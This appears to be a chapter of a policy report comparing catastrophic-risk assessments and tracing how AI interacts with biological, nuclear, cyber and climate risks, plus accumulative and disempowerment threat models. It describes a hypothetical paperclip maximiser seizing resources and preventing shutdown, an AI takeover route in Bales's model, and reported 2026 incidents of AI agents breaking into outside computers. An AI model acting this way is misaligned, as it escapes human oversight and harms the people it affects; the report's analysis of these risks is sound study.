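The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) relies mainly on the kind of opinion that Willis and colleagues used sparingly. More than 1,300 experts and leaders from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society judged 33 risks over three periods. These were some of the resulting ranks:

| Risk | 2026 | Two years | Ten years |
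|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and trade wars | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13 | 24 | 3 |
| Inequality | 10 | 7 | 7 |

AI ranks lower over two years than it does for 2026, and much higher over ten years, but the 2026 rank comes from a different question. For 2026, respondents chose the risk most likely to trigger a material global crisis. Only 4% chose AI, or roughly 50 people, and the 10th-placed risk got 3%, so a dozen or so people could have changed the order. The two-year and ten-year ranks come from severity scores. People who don't think AI is the most likely trigger of a crisis this year may still expect it to do serious harm later.

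The comparison between two and ten years is more informative, because it uses the same kind of score. AI rises by 25 places, more than any other risk. A risk can rise in rank partly because others fall, as geoeconomic confrontation does, but AI's severity score also increases by one of the largest amounts. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low over two years because respondents think its dangers are still fairly distant, or because they count them under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If respondents are counting AI's dangers under other risks, its 30th place understates their concern about it. AI contributes to misinformation, which ranks 2nd over two years, and to cyber insecurity, which ranks 6th.

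Small changes in rank from year to year also need careful interpretation. AI rose from 6th to 5th on the ten-year list since the previous survey, but natural resource shortages fell from 4th to 6th, which would have moved AI up one place even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

A respondent who expects AI to cause mass unemployment and one who expects it to cause human extinction could both give it a high score, so a high rank doesn't mean that respondents expect AI to kill a large part of humanity. The list of risks includes inflation and asset bubbles, and the Forum's chapter on AI discusses labour markets, societies and global security. The ranks of other risks also suggest that respondents aren't ranking risks only by how many people they could kill. Infectious diseases come only 27th over two years, and no geopolitical risk makes the overall ten-year top ten, though biological,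 chemical and nuclear weapons or hazards come 10th among respondents under 30.

Respondents also chose inequality as the most interconnected risk for the second year running, closely followed by economic downturn, although inequality ranks only 7th on the ten-year list. Szymanski and colleagues got a similar result from an older World Economic Forum survey, in which severe income disparity had the greatest potential to set off other risks.

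### Other official and expert assessments

In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), different specialists write about climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. The specialists don't rank the risks or estimate probabilities, and the report has no separate chapter on pandemics.

Denise Garcia, a political scientist, wrote the main article on AI. She focuses on systems that analyse battlefield data and recommend actions to commanders. She considers the gravest danger to be the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, where it could leave leaders too little time to understand a crisis. She says little about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The closest the chapter comes to discussing a loss of control is a warning that humans could start wars fought at machine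 speed and then be unable to stop them.

This narrow scope makes negotiation easier, because diplomats can discuss AI in nuclear command more readily than AI in general. It also lets Garcia describe specific gaps, such as the lack of universal rules on military AI, although 165 countries supported a United Nations resolution on military AI in November 2024 and only two opposed it. But a government using the report as a complete list of catastrophic risks would miss accidents with civilian AI and most uses of AI by terrorists. The foreword calls the risks "deeply interconnected", but apart from links within the natural world, the connection between AI and nuclear weapons is one of the few that the report covers in much detail.

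*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, examines how a hazard grows into a global or existential catastrophe. This makes it more relevant to amplification than a ranking of hazards would be. The study is based on a literature review and a survey.

The British government's National Risk Register mostly covers sudden emergencies. Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years and of other emergencies over five. They class AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that can make emergencies more likely or more severe, and in 2025 they published a separate analysis of such risks. AI therefore does not appear on the register's main chart of likelihood and impact. A minister who looked only at that chart would miss it, though its absence doesn't mean that officials consider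 it minor.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American journal and organisation, combines its assessment of global threats into a single figure, the Doomsday Clock. In January 2026 its experts moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, citing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI among their reasons. The setting reflects how worried the experts are, but a second has no fixed meaning, so nobody can work out how much of the change was due to AI.

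### A forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the numbers that most of these assessments lack. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and Clancy later used some of its forecasts in his work on the returns to science. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These were their median forecasts for the period to 2100:

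| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause human extinction. Where they placed AI therefore depends on the severity of the outcome. Dividing their median forecasts for extinction by those for catastrophe roughly suggests they thought about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty. The experts thought AI was the most likely cause of both outcomes.

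In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. These underestimates are a reason to distrust forecasts that depended on slow progress. But participants who did better on the short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about the long-term risks, so the check doesn't show which group's extinction forecasts were more accurate.

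### Why AI's position varies so much

| Assessment | Who judged | Period | Interactions | AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | RAND researchers reviewing published work | 30 years | One of four main factors, with examples but no estimates | Unranked; mainly amplifies other risks |
| World Economic Forum | More than 1,300 surveyed experts and leaders | 2026, two years and ten years | Survey question on connections, separate from the severity ranks | 8th, 30th and 5th |
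| Global Challenges Foundation | Invited specialists | No fixed period | Mostly mentioned; AI and nuclear weapons discussed in some detail | Unranked; military use only |
| UK National Risk Register | Government officials | Two or five years | Risks mostly assessed one at a time | A chronic risk, outside the main chart |
| Doomsday Clock | The Bulletin's experts | No fixed period | Mentioned | One of several reasons for the setting |
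| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters and subject experts | To 2100 | No separate estimates | Above nuclear weapons for extinction; the groups disagree about catastrophe |

Some of the differences come from how far ahead each assessment looks. An assessment that looks two years ahead will favour dangers that are already happening, such as trade wars, and AI ranks higher in the Forum's survey over ten years. But Willis and colleagues looked 30 years ahead and still found no compelling evidence for an AI takeover, because they required stronger evidence than an opinion survey does.

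"AI" also covers different things in each assessment. Garcia writes about military systems, the Forum includes effects on jobs, and RAND's researchers cover almost everything from biased algorithms to human disempowerment. These differences in scope affect where each assessment places AI, even before anyone judges how dangerous it is.

AI's place in an assessment also depends on how assessors classify disasters that involve more than one risk. Suppose that three disasters each have a 1% chance of happening: terrorists use AI to create a deadly virus, a false warning from an AI system starts a nuclear war, and people lose control of an advanced AI system. An assessor who classifies disasters by what directly kills people would give pandemics, nuclear war and AI 1% each. One who classifies them by the technology behind them would give AI about 3% and the others nothing. The two agree on the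 facts and the total, but the first would tell a government that AI is no worse than the other risks, and the second would say that AI accounts for all of the risk. Willis and colleagues avoid the choice by discussing the same pathways under both AI and the other risks. This works in a report without totals, but anyone who added up the chapters would count some disasters twice.

The choice of forecasters can matter just as much. In the tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe nearly six times as high as the superforecasters did. The experts knew more about the technology, but some had probably entered the field because they were already worried about it. The superforecasters had a strong record on short-term questions, but that may be weak evidence of how well they can forecast a technology that changes quickly.

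## How does advanced AI affect other catastrophic risks, and how do they affect it?

RAND's researchers concluded that AI mainly makes other risks worse, but they didn't estimate how much worse. An estimate would require tracing each connection step by step, from an AI system to the deaths of a large part of humanity. Researchers have measured some of these steps in experiments or tests and modelled others from assumptions. The rest, usually the steps closest to the catastrophe, are conjecture.

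### Biological weapons

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a pathway in which someone who wants to cause a pandemic uses AI to help design, produce and release a pathogen, which then spreads. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help by explaining methods and solving problems, and biological design tools could help by proposing new proteins or even whole genomes. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that 16 genomes composed with AI had produced working viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people.

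Producing a pathogen takes laboratory skill, and the best experiment so far tested whether AI helps novices with this step. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

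The main measure was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the difference gives no reason to think AI hindered people. But the trial doesn't show that AI was useless either, because with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

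The AI group did better on some other measures. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

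One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and which text conveys badly. Both groups, for example, rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found another cause. The models had often given wrong advice, even about planning that needed no manual skill. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard in any case. Both articles come from SecureBio, a group that works on biological threats, and neither reports a new trial.

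Evidence on newer models comes mostly from the companies that make them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it can help with new ones. In June 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached only CB-1, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with access to it without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, also put that model below CB-2, because its failings limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

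Anthropic has also tested how much its models help specialists. The commentator Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from November 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The time saved is an estimate because no second group did the same work without AI. Most participants said they could not have done the work in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Before this test, *Review of the CB risk determination* had urged Anthropic to run larger tests with people and to let outsiders assess the risk.

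The evidence therefore lacks a strong test of novices using recent models. Hong and colleagues studied novices with a strong design, but the models they used are now old. Anthropic tested much newer models, with weaker comparisons and mostly expert participants. A randomised trial of novices with 2026 models would help fill this gap, but it would still measure only how likely an attempt is to succeed.

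AI could also change the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people try to cause a pandemic over a decade and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The total risk is about 1%. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the total rises to about 1.4%. If AI also convinces ten times as many people that an attempt is worth making, the total rises to about 13%.

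Almost nothing is known about this second effect, so it is one of the weakest steps in the chain. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic blocked multiple accounts for activity that could have supported the development of such weapons. This doesn't show how many of the users meant harm or could have succeeded. AI systems might also start such a project themselves, but Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of one doing so. The last step is also uncertain, because a pathogen made by an attacker may not spread around the world. The anthrax letters of 2001, the worst biological attack in recent American history, killed five people.

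### Nuclear warning and decisions

In the most discussed path from AI to nuclear war, a warning system that uses AI reports an attack that isn't happening, leaders believe it and launch their missiles, and the other side retaliates. Scientists have modelled the famine that could follow, but the earlier steps are conjecture because governments keep their warning systems secret and there are no public trials of AI in them.

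The weakest step is the leaders' decision. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. AI might prevent such alarms by comparing more kinds of data than a human crew can, but people may trust it more if it raises fewer false alarms. To use invented numbers, if a serious false alarm happens once in ten years and leaders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on it, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. If AI cuts false alarms to one in a hundred years, but greater trust in the system raises the chance that leaders act on one to 1 in 50, the yearly risk doubles to 2 in 10,000.

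A human makes the final decision in both cases, so requiring human involvement would not by itself prevent the increase. Such a rule became part of American diplomacy with China in November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two presidents agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a broader account of the conversation, reporting that Xi wanted both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An agreement could better address the weak step if it also specified how much time and independent evidence a leader must have before acting on a warning.

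### Cyberattacks on vital infrastructure

An attacker could use AI to find flaws in software, break into the computers that run power grids or water supplies, and cause physical damage. The damage would become a global catastrophe only if it spread across many countries and lasted long enough for food, water and medical care to fail.

In Anthropic's tests in June 2026, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber skills such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. By September, Opus 5.5 equalled or beat a later version, Mythos 5.1, on every cyber test that Anthropic reported, though the company saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new ways of attacking. These results measure the models' skill, not what the public can do with them. For example, Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, detects requests about cyberattacks and passes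 them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Malicious software has caused physical damage before. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of Stuxnet, which reportedly put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010. But Stuxnet had a narrow target, and Iran's other infrastructure kept running. The weakest step in the argument is from local damage to a long infrastructure failure in many countries at once, and nobody has shown that AI makes such a failure likely. Engineers can often restore power within days, and would need much longer mainly if an attack destroyed equipment that is hard to replace.

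Shared technology makes it more plausible for many systems to fail at once. If many companies use the same AI model or software, one flaw can affect them all. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into outside computers, sometimes with many agents acting together. These incidents are evidence that many systems can fail together, though the harm was far below the scale of a global catastrophe.

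Attempts to defend against AI can also cause failures. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi described another rise in cyber incidents. Most of the organisations affected denied being attacked and blamed systems overloaded by AI or crashes caused by hurried software patches. He was plainly sceptical of these denials. If they were true, the patches are a small example of a remedy for one risk making another worse. When AI finds flaws faster, engineers have less time to test each patch before installing it everywhere.

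### Energy demand and climate

AI companies need electricity for their data centres, and burning coal or gas to generate it adds to global warming. Researchers can measure the electricity use and model the warming, so this chain has better evidence than the others. The evidence suggests that AI's electricity use adds little to the risk of catastrophe through warming.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites a finding that 200 leading digital companies account for 0.8% of the world's energy-related emissions. The figure covers everything these companies do, not just AI. The world total is roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the companies' share is about 0.3 billion tonnes. Climate scientists estimate that every trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. At that rate, 50 years of the companies' emissions would add less than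 0.01 °C, and emissions ten times as high would add about 0.07 °C.

AI's indirect effects on the climate could be much larger. Engineers might use it to design better batteries, oil companies might use it to find more oil, and faster economic growth could raise demand for almost everything. These effects are conjecture, and nobody knows whether they would raise or lower emissions overall. The last step in the direct chain is the weakest, because a small amount of extra warming would cause a catastrophe only if the climate or a society were already very close to a threshold.

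### How AI could lower other risks

Like most lists of connections between AI and other risks, *Dimensional Characterization* looks for ways AI could cause harm. But the same AI abilities could also protect people. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, a survey of AI, pandemics, supervolcanoes and solar storms, ranks AI as probably the most dangerous of the four, but also argues that AI might reduce the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and solar storms. Like the dangers, each of these benefits depends on a chain of steps and deserves the same scrutiny.

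AI could help researchers design vaccines faster, but the bottleneck is getting from a design to billions of doses. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Designing it instantly with AI would have saved only about two days. AI would help much more if it shortened clinical trials or manufacturing, or if researchers used it before an outbreak to design vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Nobody has yet shown that it can do these things on the scale a catastrophe would require.

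Better disease surveillance could also help a great deal, because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days earlier means finding it with one-eighth as many infections. This simple model assumes that governments act on the warning, but they may hesitate if the system has raised false alarms before. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* mentions a company, Radical Numerics, that says its AI model can recognise both natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection. Investigators might also use AI to trace a pathogen to its maker, which could deter some attackers, but an attacker might use AI to design a pathogen that existing tracing methods would miss.

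Some of AI's benefit to forecasting has already been measured. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their weather model, GraphCast, beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures they compared, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Earlier storm warnings can save lives and crops. But this success is only weak evidence that AI could forecast a global catastrophe, because a weather model is trained on decades of daily records, and no comparable record exists for nuclear wars or societal collapses.

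Whether AI raises or lowers a risk overall can depend on the severity of the disaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious biological attack in a given decade is 1%, and that one in five such attacks would become a global catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.2%. If AI doubles the chance of an attack but better defences mean that only one in twenty becomes a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe falls to 0.1%, even though attacks are more likely.

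The order of events also matters, because an attacker could use a new model on the day of its release, while a government might need years to build vaccine factories. If attacks had doubled and the defences were not yet ready, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.4%, twice its original level. This is a strong argument for building defences early. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab aims to use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and to stop anyone from using AI to build a weapon. According to Hindustan Times, it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

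Some of the most useful defences against AI-assisted biological attacks have little to do with AI. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order blocks the customer whether or not AI helped with the plan. RAND recommends several layers of protection, including checks on orders for dangerous materials, limits on access to AI models, and ways to detect misuse. In 2026 the United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

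### How other crises could affect AI

The links in the other direction have much less evidence. Most are conjecture, and nearly every crisis could make AI either more dangerous or less:

| Crisis | How it could raise the risk from AI | How it could lower the risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | Armed forces use AI systems with little testing, and talks on safety stop | Fighting destroys chip factories or data centres |
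| Rivalry without war | Each side fears that a pause would hand the lead to the other | Fear of an accident brings the two sides together |
| Economic shock | Companies cut safety staff and hurry products to market | Investors stop paying for larger models |
| Pandemic | Officials have less time for oversight, and relax limits on biological AI to speed up treatments | Shortages of staff and equipment delay new systems |

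In the earlier illustration, a great-power war raised the chance of an AI catastrophe from 8% to 18%. But factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war there could set AI development back by years. If researchers used that time to make AI safer, the chance of catastrophe could even be lower with a war than without one. An analyst who assumes that war always speeds up AI development overlooks this possibility. However, companies would still have their installed chips, and a government at war might take these over and use them less carefully.

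The risks from war and AI can also increase each other. In the geopolitical pathway in *Dimensional Characterization*, a race to develop AI raises tension between countries until some event, perhaps a minor one, starts a war. Tension could also speed up the race, because each government would have more reason to fear falling behind. The paper's closest precedent is the Cold War, when rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union made wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan worse. The two countries never fought each other directly, so the precedent is better evidence that rivalry spreads conflict than that it leads to a great-power war. The weakest step in the pathway is the triggering event, which could be almost anything.

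A global collapse would probably stop the development of advanced AI. Training the largest models requires reliable electricity, specialised factories and thousands of skilled people, and survivors short of food would have none of these to spare. But the collapse might only postpone the danger, because the survivors' descendants could rebuild an industrial society and develop AI again, perhaps with help from old research papers and stored copies of models. They might be more careful because they knew about the collapse, or less careful because they were poor and in a hurry.

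A collapse could also expose a latent risk like the one in the geoengineering example. Suppose people come to rely on AI to run power grids, plan harvests and diagnose illness, and few can still do this work themselves. A pandemic or war that shut down the data centres would take away those services just when people needed them most. This too is conjecture, but keeping manual controls and training enough people to use them would be an inexpensive precaution.

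### Rivalry and the US–China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent expected the two sides to warn each other promptly about serious incidents and to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

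Such a channel could weaken the loop between rivalry and AI. If one country's runaway AI agent damaged computers in the other, officials there might mistake the damage for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, if the other side believed it. A government that had attacked deliberately might also claim that its AI had malfunctioned, so the warning would need supporting evidence.

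Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that neither the US nor the Chinese government yet receives the information it would have to pass on. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing body has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the UK AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. On this view, the weakest step is a company telling its government about an incident it has discovered.

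Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures but also promised closer cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts told CNA that the new restrictions would test the fragile improvement in relations.

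Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both policies could reduce risk. If the restrictions slow China's developers, American companies may feel able to spend more time on safety. But if China's leaders conclude that the United States wants to keep them permanently behind, they have less reason to report an accident that would reveal how far their own systems have advanced. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and the channel is so new that there is no public record of either side using it in an emergency.

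## Could AI cause a catastrophe through many interacting harms?

AI could make a war or a pandemic more likely, but it could also do many kinds of damage on its own, from spreading disinformation to putting people out of work. These harms can interact, just as separate catastrophes can. Some researchers think the combination could lead to an existential catastrophe even if no AI system tried to take over.

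### A sudden takeover or a slow build-up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes resources and stops anyone from switching it off because both help it make paperclips, not because it is hostile to people. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nobody can stop it.

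Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions. Society may partly recover from some of them, but it becomes more fragile over time, until a triggering event leads to a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

She illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust official information can't agree on what to do. Governments are too busy at home to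 help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The scenario shows how earlier harms could make a blackout much worse. It is less convincing as an example of small harms adding up to a catastrophe, because the attack that triggers the collapse would be a disaster even in a healthy society. Kasirzadeh claims that a modest shock could cause a collapse once society is fragile. A better test of this claim would start with a modest shock, such as a blackout in one country, and explain why the fragile society collapses when a healthy one would recover.

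### Bales's polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He makes three assumptions about the coming decades. First, power stays spread among many people and institutions, so no single actor can ignore united opposition from the rest of the world. Second, change is fast, but slow enough for people to follow and respond to, at least with the help of AI tools. Third, AI agents become common, but none has unlimited goals like the paperclip maximiser's. These assumptions exclude the usual conditions for an AI takeover, so Bales can ask whether things could still go badly wrong.

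In his model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and the result will be an existential catastrophe.

The claim about several harms has the best evidence. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. The claim can be true without all of these happening, and some had already begun when he finished the paper in February 2025.

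Harms that interact can cost more than the sum of what each would cost alone. Suppose AI-assisted cyberattacks alone would cost a country £20 billion a year and AI-generated disinformation alone would cost £10 billion. If the disinformation also led people to ignore emergency instructions, and this raised the cost of the cyberattacks to £40 billion, the total would be £50 billion instead of £30 billion.

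Bales doesn't try to work through every pair of harms. He looks for harms that reduce society's ability to deal with all the others, and finds four ways this could happen:

- Inequality can produce a group of ambitious people who are shut out of the elite and use popular anger to fight it. Bales bases this on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.
- Constant attacks and accidents can use up money, staff and patience, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
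- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.
- Disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what is going wrong.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Bales doesn't estimate how large their effects would be. He acknowledges that some interactions reduce harm, but sets them aside. For instance, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents several other harms.

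The claim about catastrophe is the most speculative, as Bales says. He describes three routes. First, a few people, companies or states could gain extreme power and use AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it. Second, competition could push organisations to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, until these systems make most of the important ones and pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as GDP, instead of human well-being. Third, AI systems could take over. In a society already in crisis, they might hold a great deal of power before they tried to take more, and people would be less able to notice and resist. A system could then succeed with less ability and less desire for power than it would need today.

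Some of these outcomes deliberately contradict Bales's starting assumptions, which describe only how the process begins. The takeover route also means the decisive and accumulative hypotheses can both be true, since years of smaller harms could make a decisive event possible.

Bales argues that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, but he doesn't claim that it is likely. He compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. A series of plausible steps can still have a low overall probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that his assumptions have a 50% chance of holding, that several serious harms then have an 80% chance of occurring, and that these have a 50% chance of making each other much worse. If the result has a 5% chance of being an existential catastrophe, the overall risk is 1%, ten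 times Toby Ord's figure for nuclear war. If that last chance, for which there is the least evidence, is 0.1% instead, the overall risk is only 0.02%.

### Losing influence without a crisis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that might never feel like a crisis. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy and content. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the revenue and staffed the army, that reason would weaken even if the constitution stayed the same.

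This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. Making each system do what its owner wants is not enough to prevent it, because a company may still use such a system to replace its workers. The changes can also reinforce each other. For example, owners of automated companies could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, then use that influence to resist taxes or limits on automation.

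Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. If AI raises output to 400 but the share paid in wages falls to 20%, workers receive 80 units. They are richer than before, but the economy depends on them much less. If their share falls to 10%, they receive 40 and are poorer in absolute terms too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the extreme of this second case, where people have lost their jobs and can't afford basic necessities.

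One objection is that people have adapted to new technology before. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, whereas AI could compete with people at almost all tasks, including those in any new jobs it creates. They also doubt that people could easily agree to stop, because a company or country that held back would fall behind its rivals.

The three arguments overlap, and Bales cites Kulveit and colleagues when he discusses the loss of control. But they disagree about what builds up and how it ends:

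| | What builds up | Does it need a triggering event? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Damage to society's resilience | Yes | Collapse without recovery |
| Bales | Harms that weaken society's ability to respond | Not necessarily | Extreme concentration of power, AI systems in charge of most decisions, or a takeover |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Replacement of people by AI | No | Permanent loss of human influence, possibly amid prosperity |

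### Shared flaws and chain reactions

Like separate catastrophes, harms from AI can share a cause, such as a flaw in a model that many organisations use. One harm can also set off another, as when a power cut takes down the phone network. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that many failures at once therefore do not prove a chain reaction.

The expected damage depends on whether failures share a cause or one triggers another. Suppose a power network and a phone network each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and each failure costs £1 billion. If the failures are independent, the average yearly cost is £200 million. If a shared flaw always makes both fail together, the average is still £200 million, though disasters are rarer and larger. If each network still has a 10% chance of failing by itself but a power failure also brings down the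 phones, the phones' total chance of failing rises to 19% and the average cost to £290 million.

A shared flaw can also raise the average cost if two failures at once do more damage than the same two failures would separately. Suppose there are too few repair crews to deal with both, so a double failure costs £5 billion instead of £2 billion. The average cost is then £230 million if the failures are independent and £500 million if they come from a shared flaw. This is a simple version of Bales's point about exhausted institutions.

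The two problems also call for different precautions. Using several different AI models protects against a shared flaw but does little for a phone network that has no backup power. Batteries would keep the network working during a power cut but wouldn't help if a software flaw disabled it directly.

### Would the loss be permanent?

To be existential, a catastrophe must cause a permanent loss, and Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three kinds: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't be rebuilt, and the loss of meaningful human influence over the future. They then divide the existential risk from AI into two parts:

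Existential risk = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and Q is the chance that none of the three kinds of permanent loss follows it. They give no estimates, but invented numbers show how much the first part of the risk depends on Q. If C has a 10% chance and Q is 95%, that part is 0.5%. If Q is 99.9%, it is 0.01%. The second part covers gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any catastrophe.

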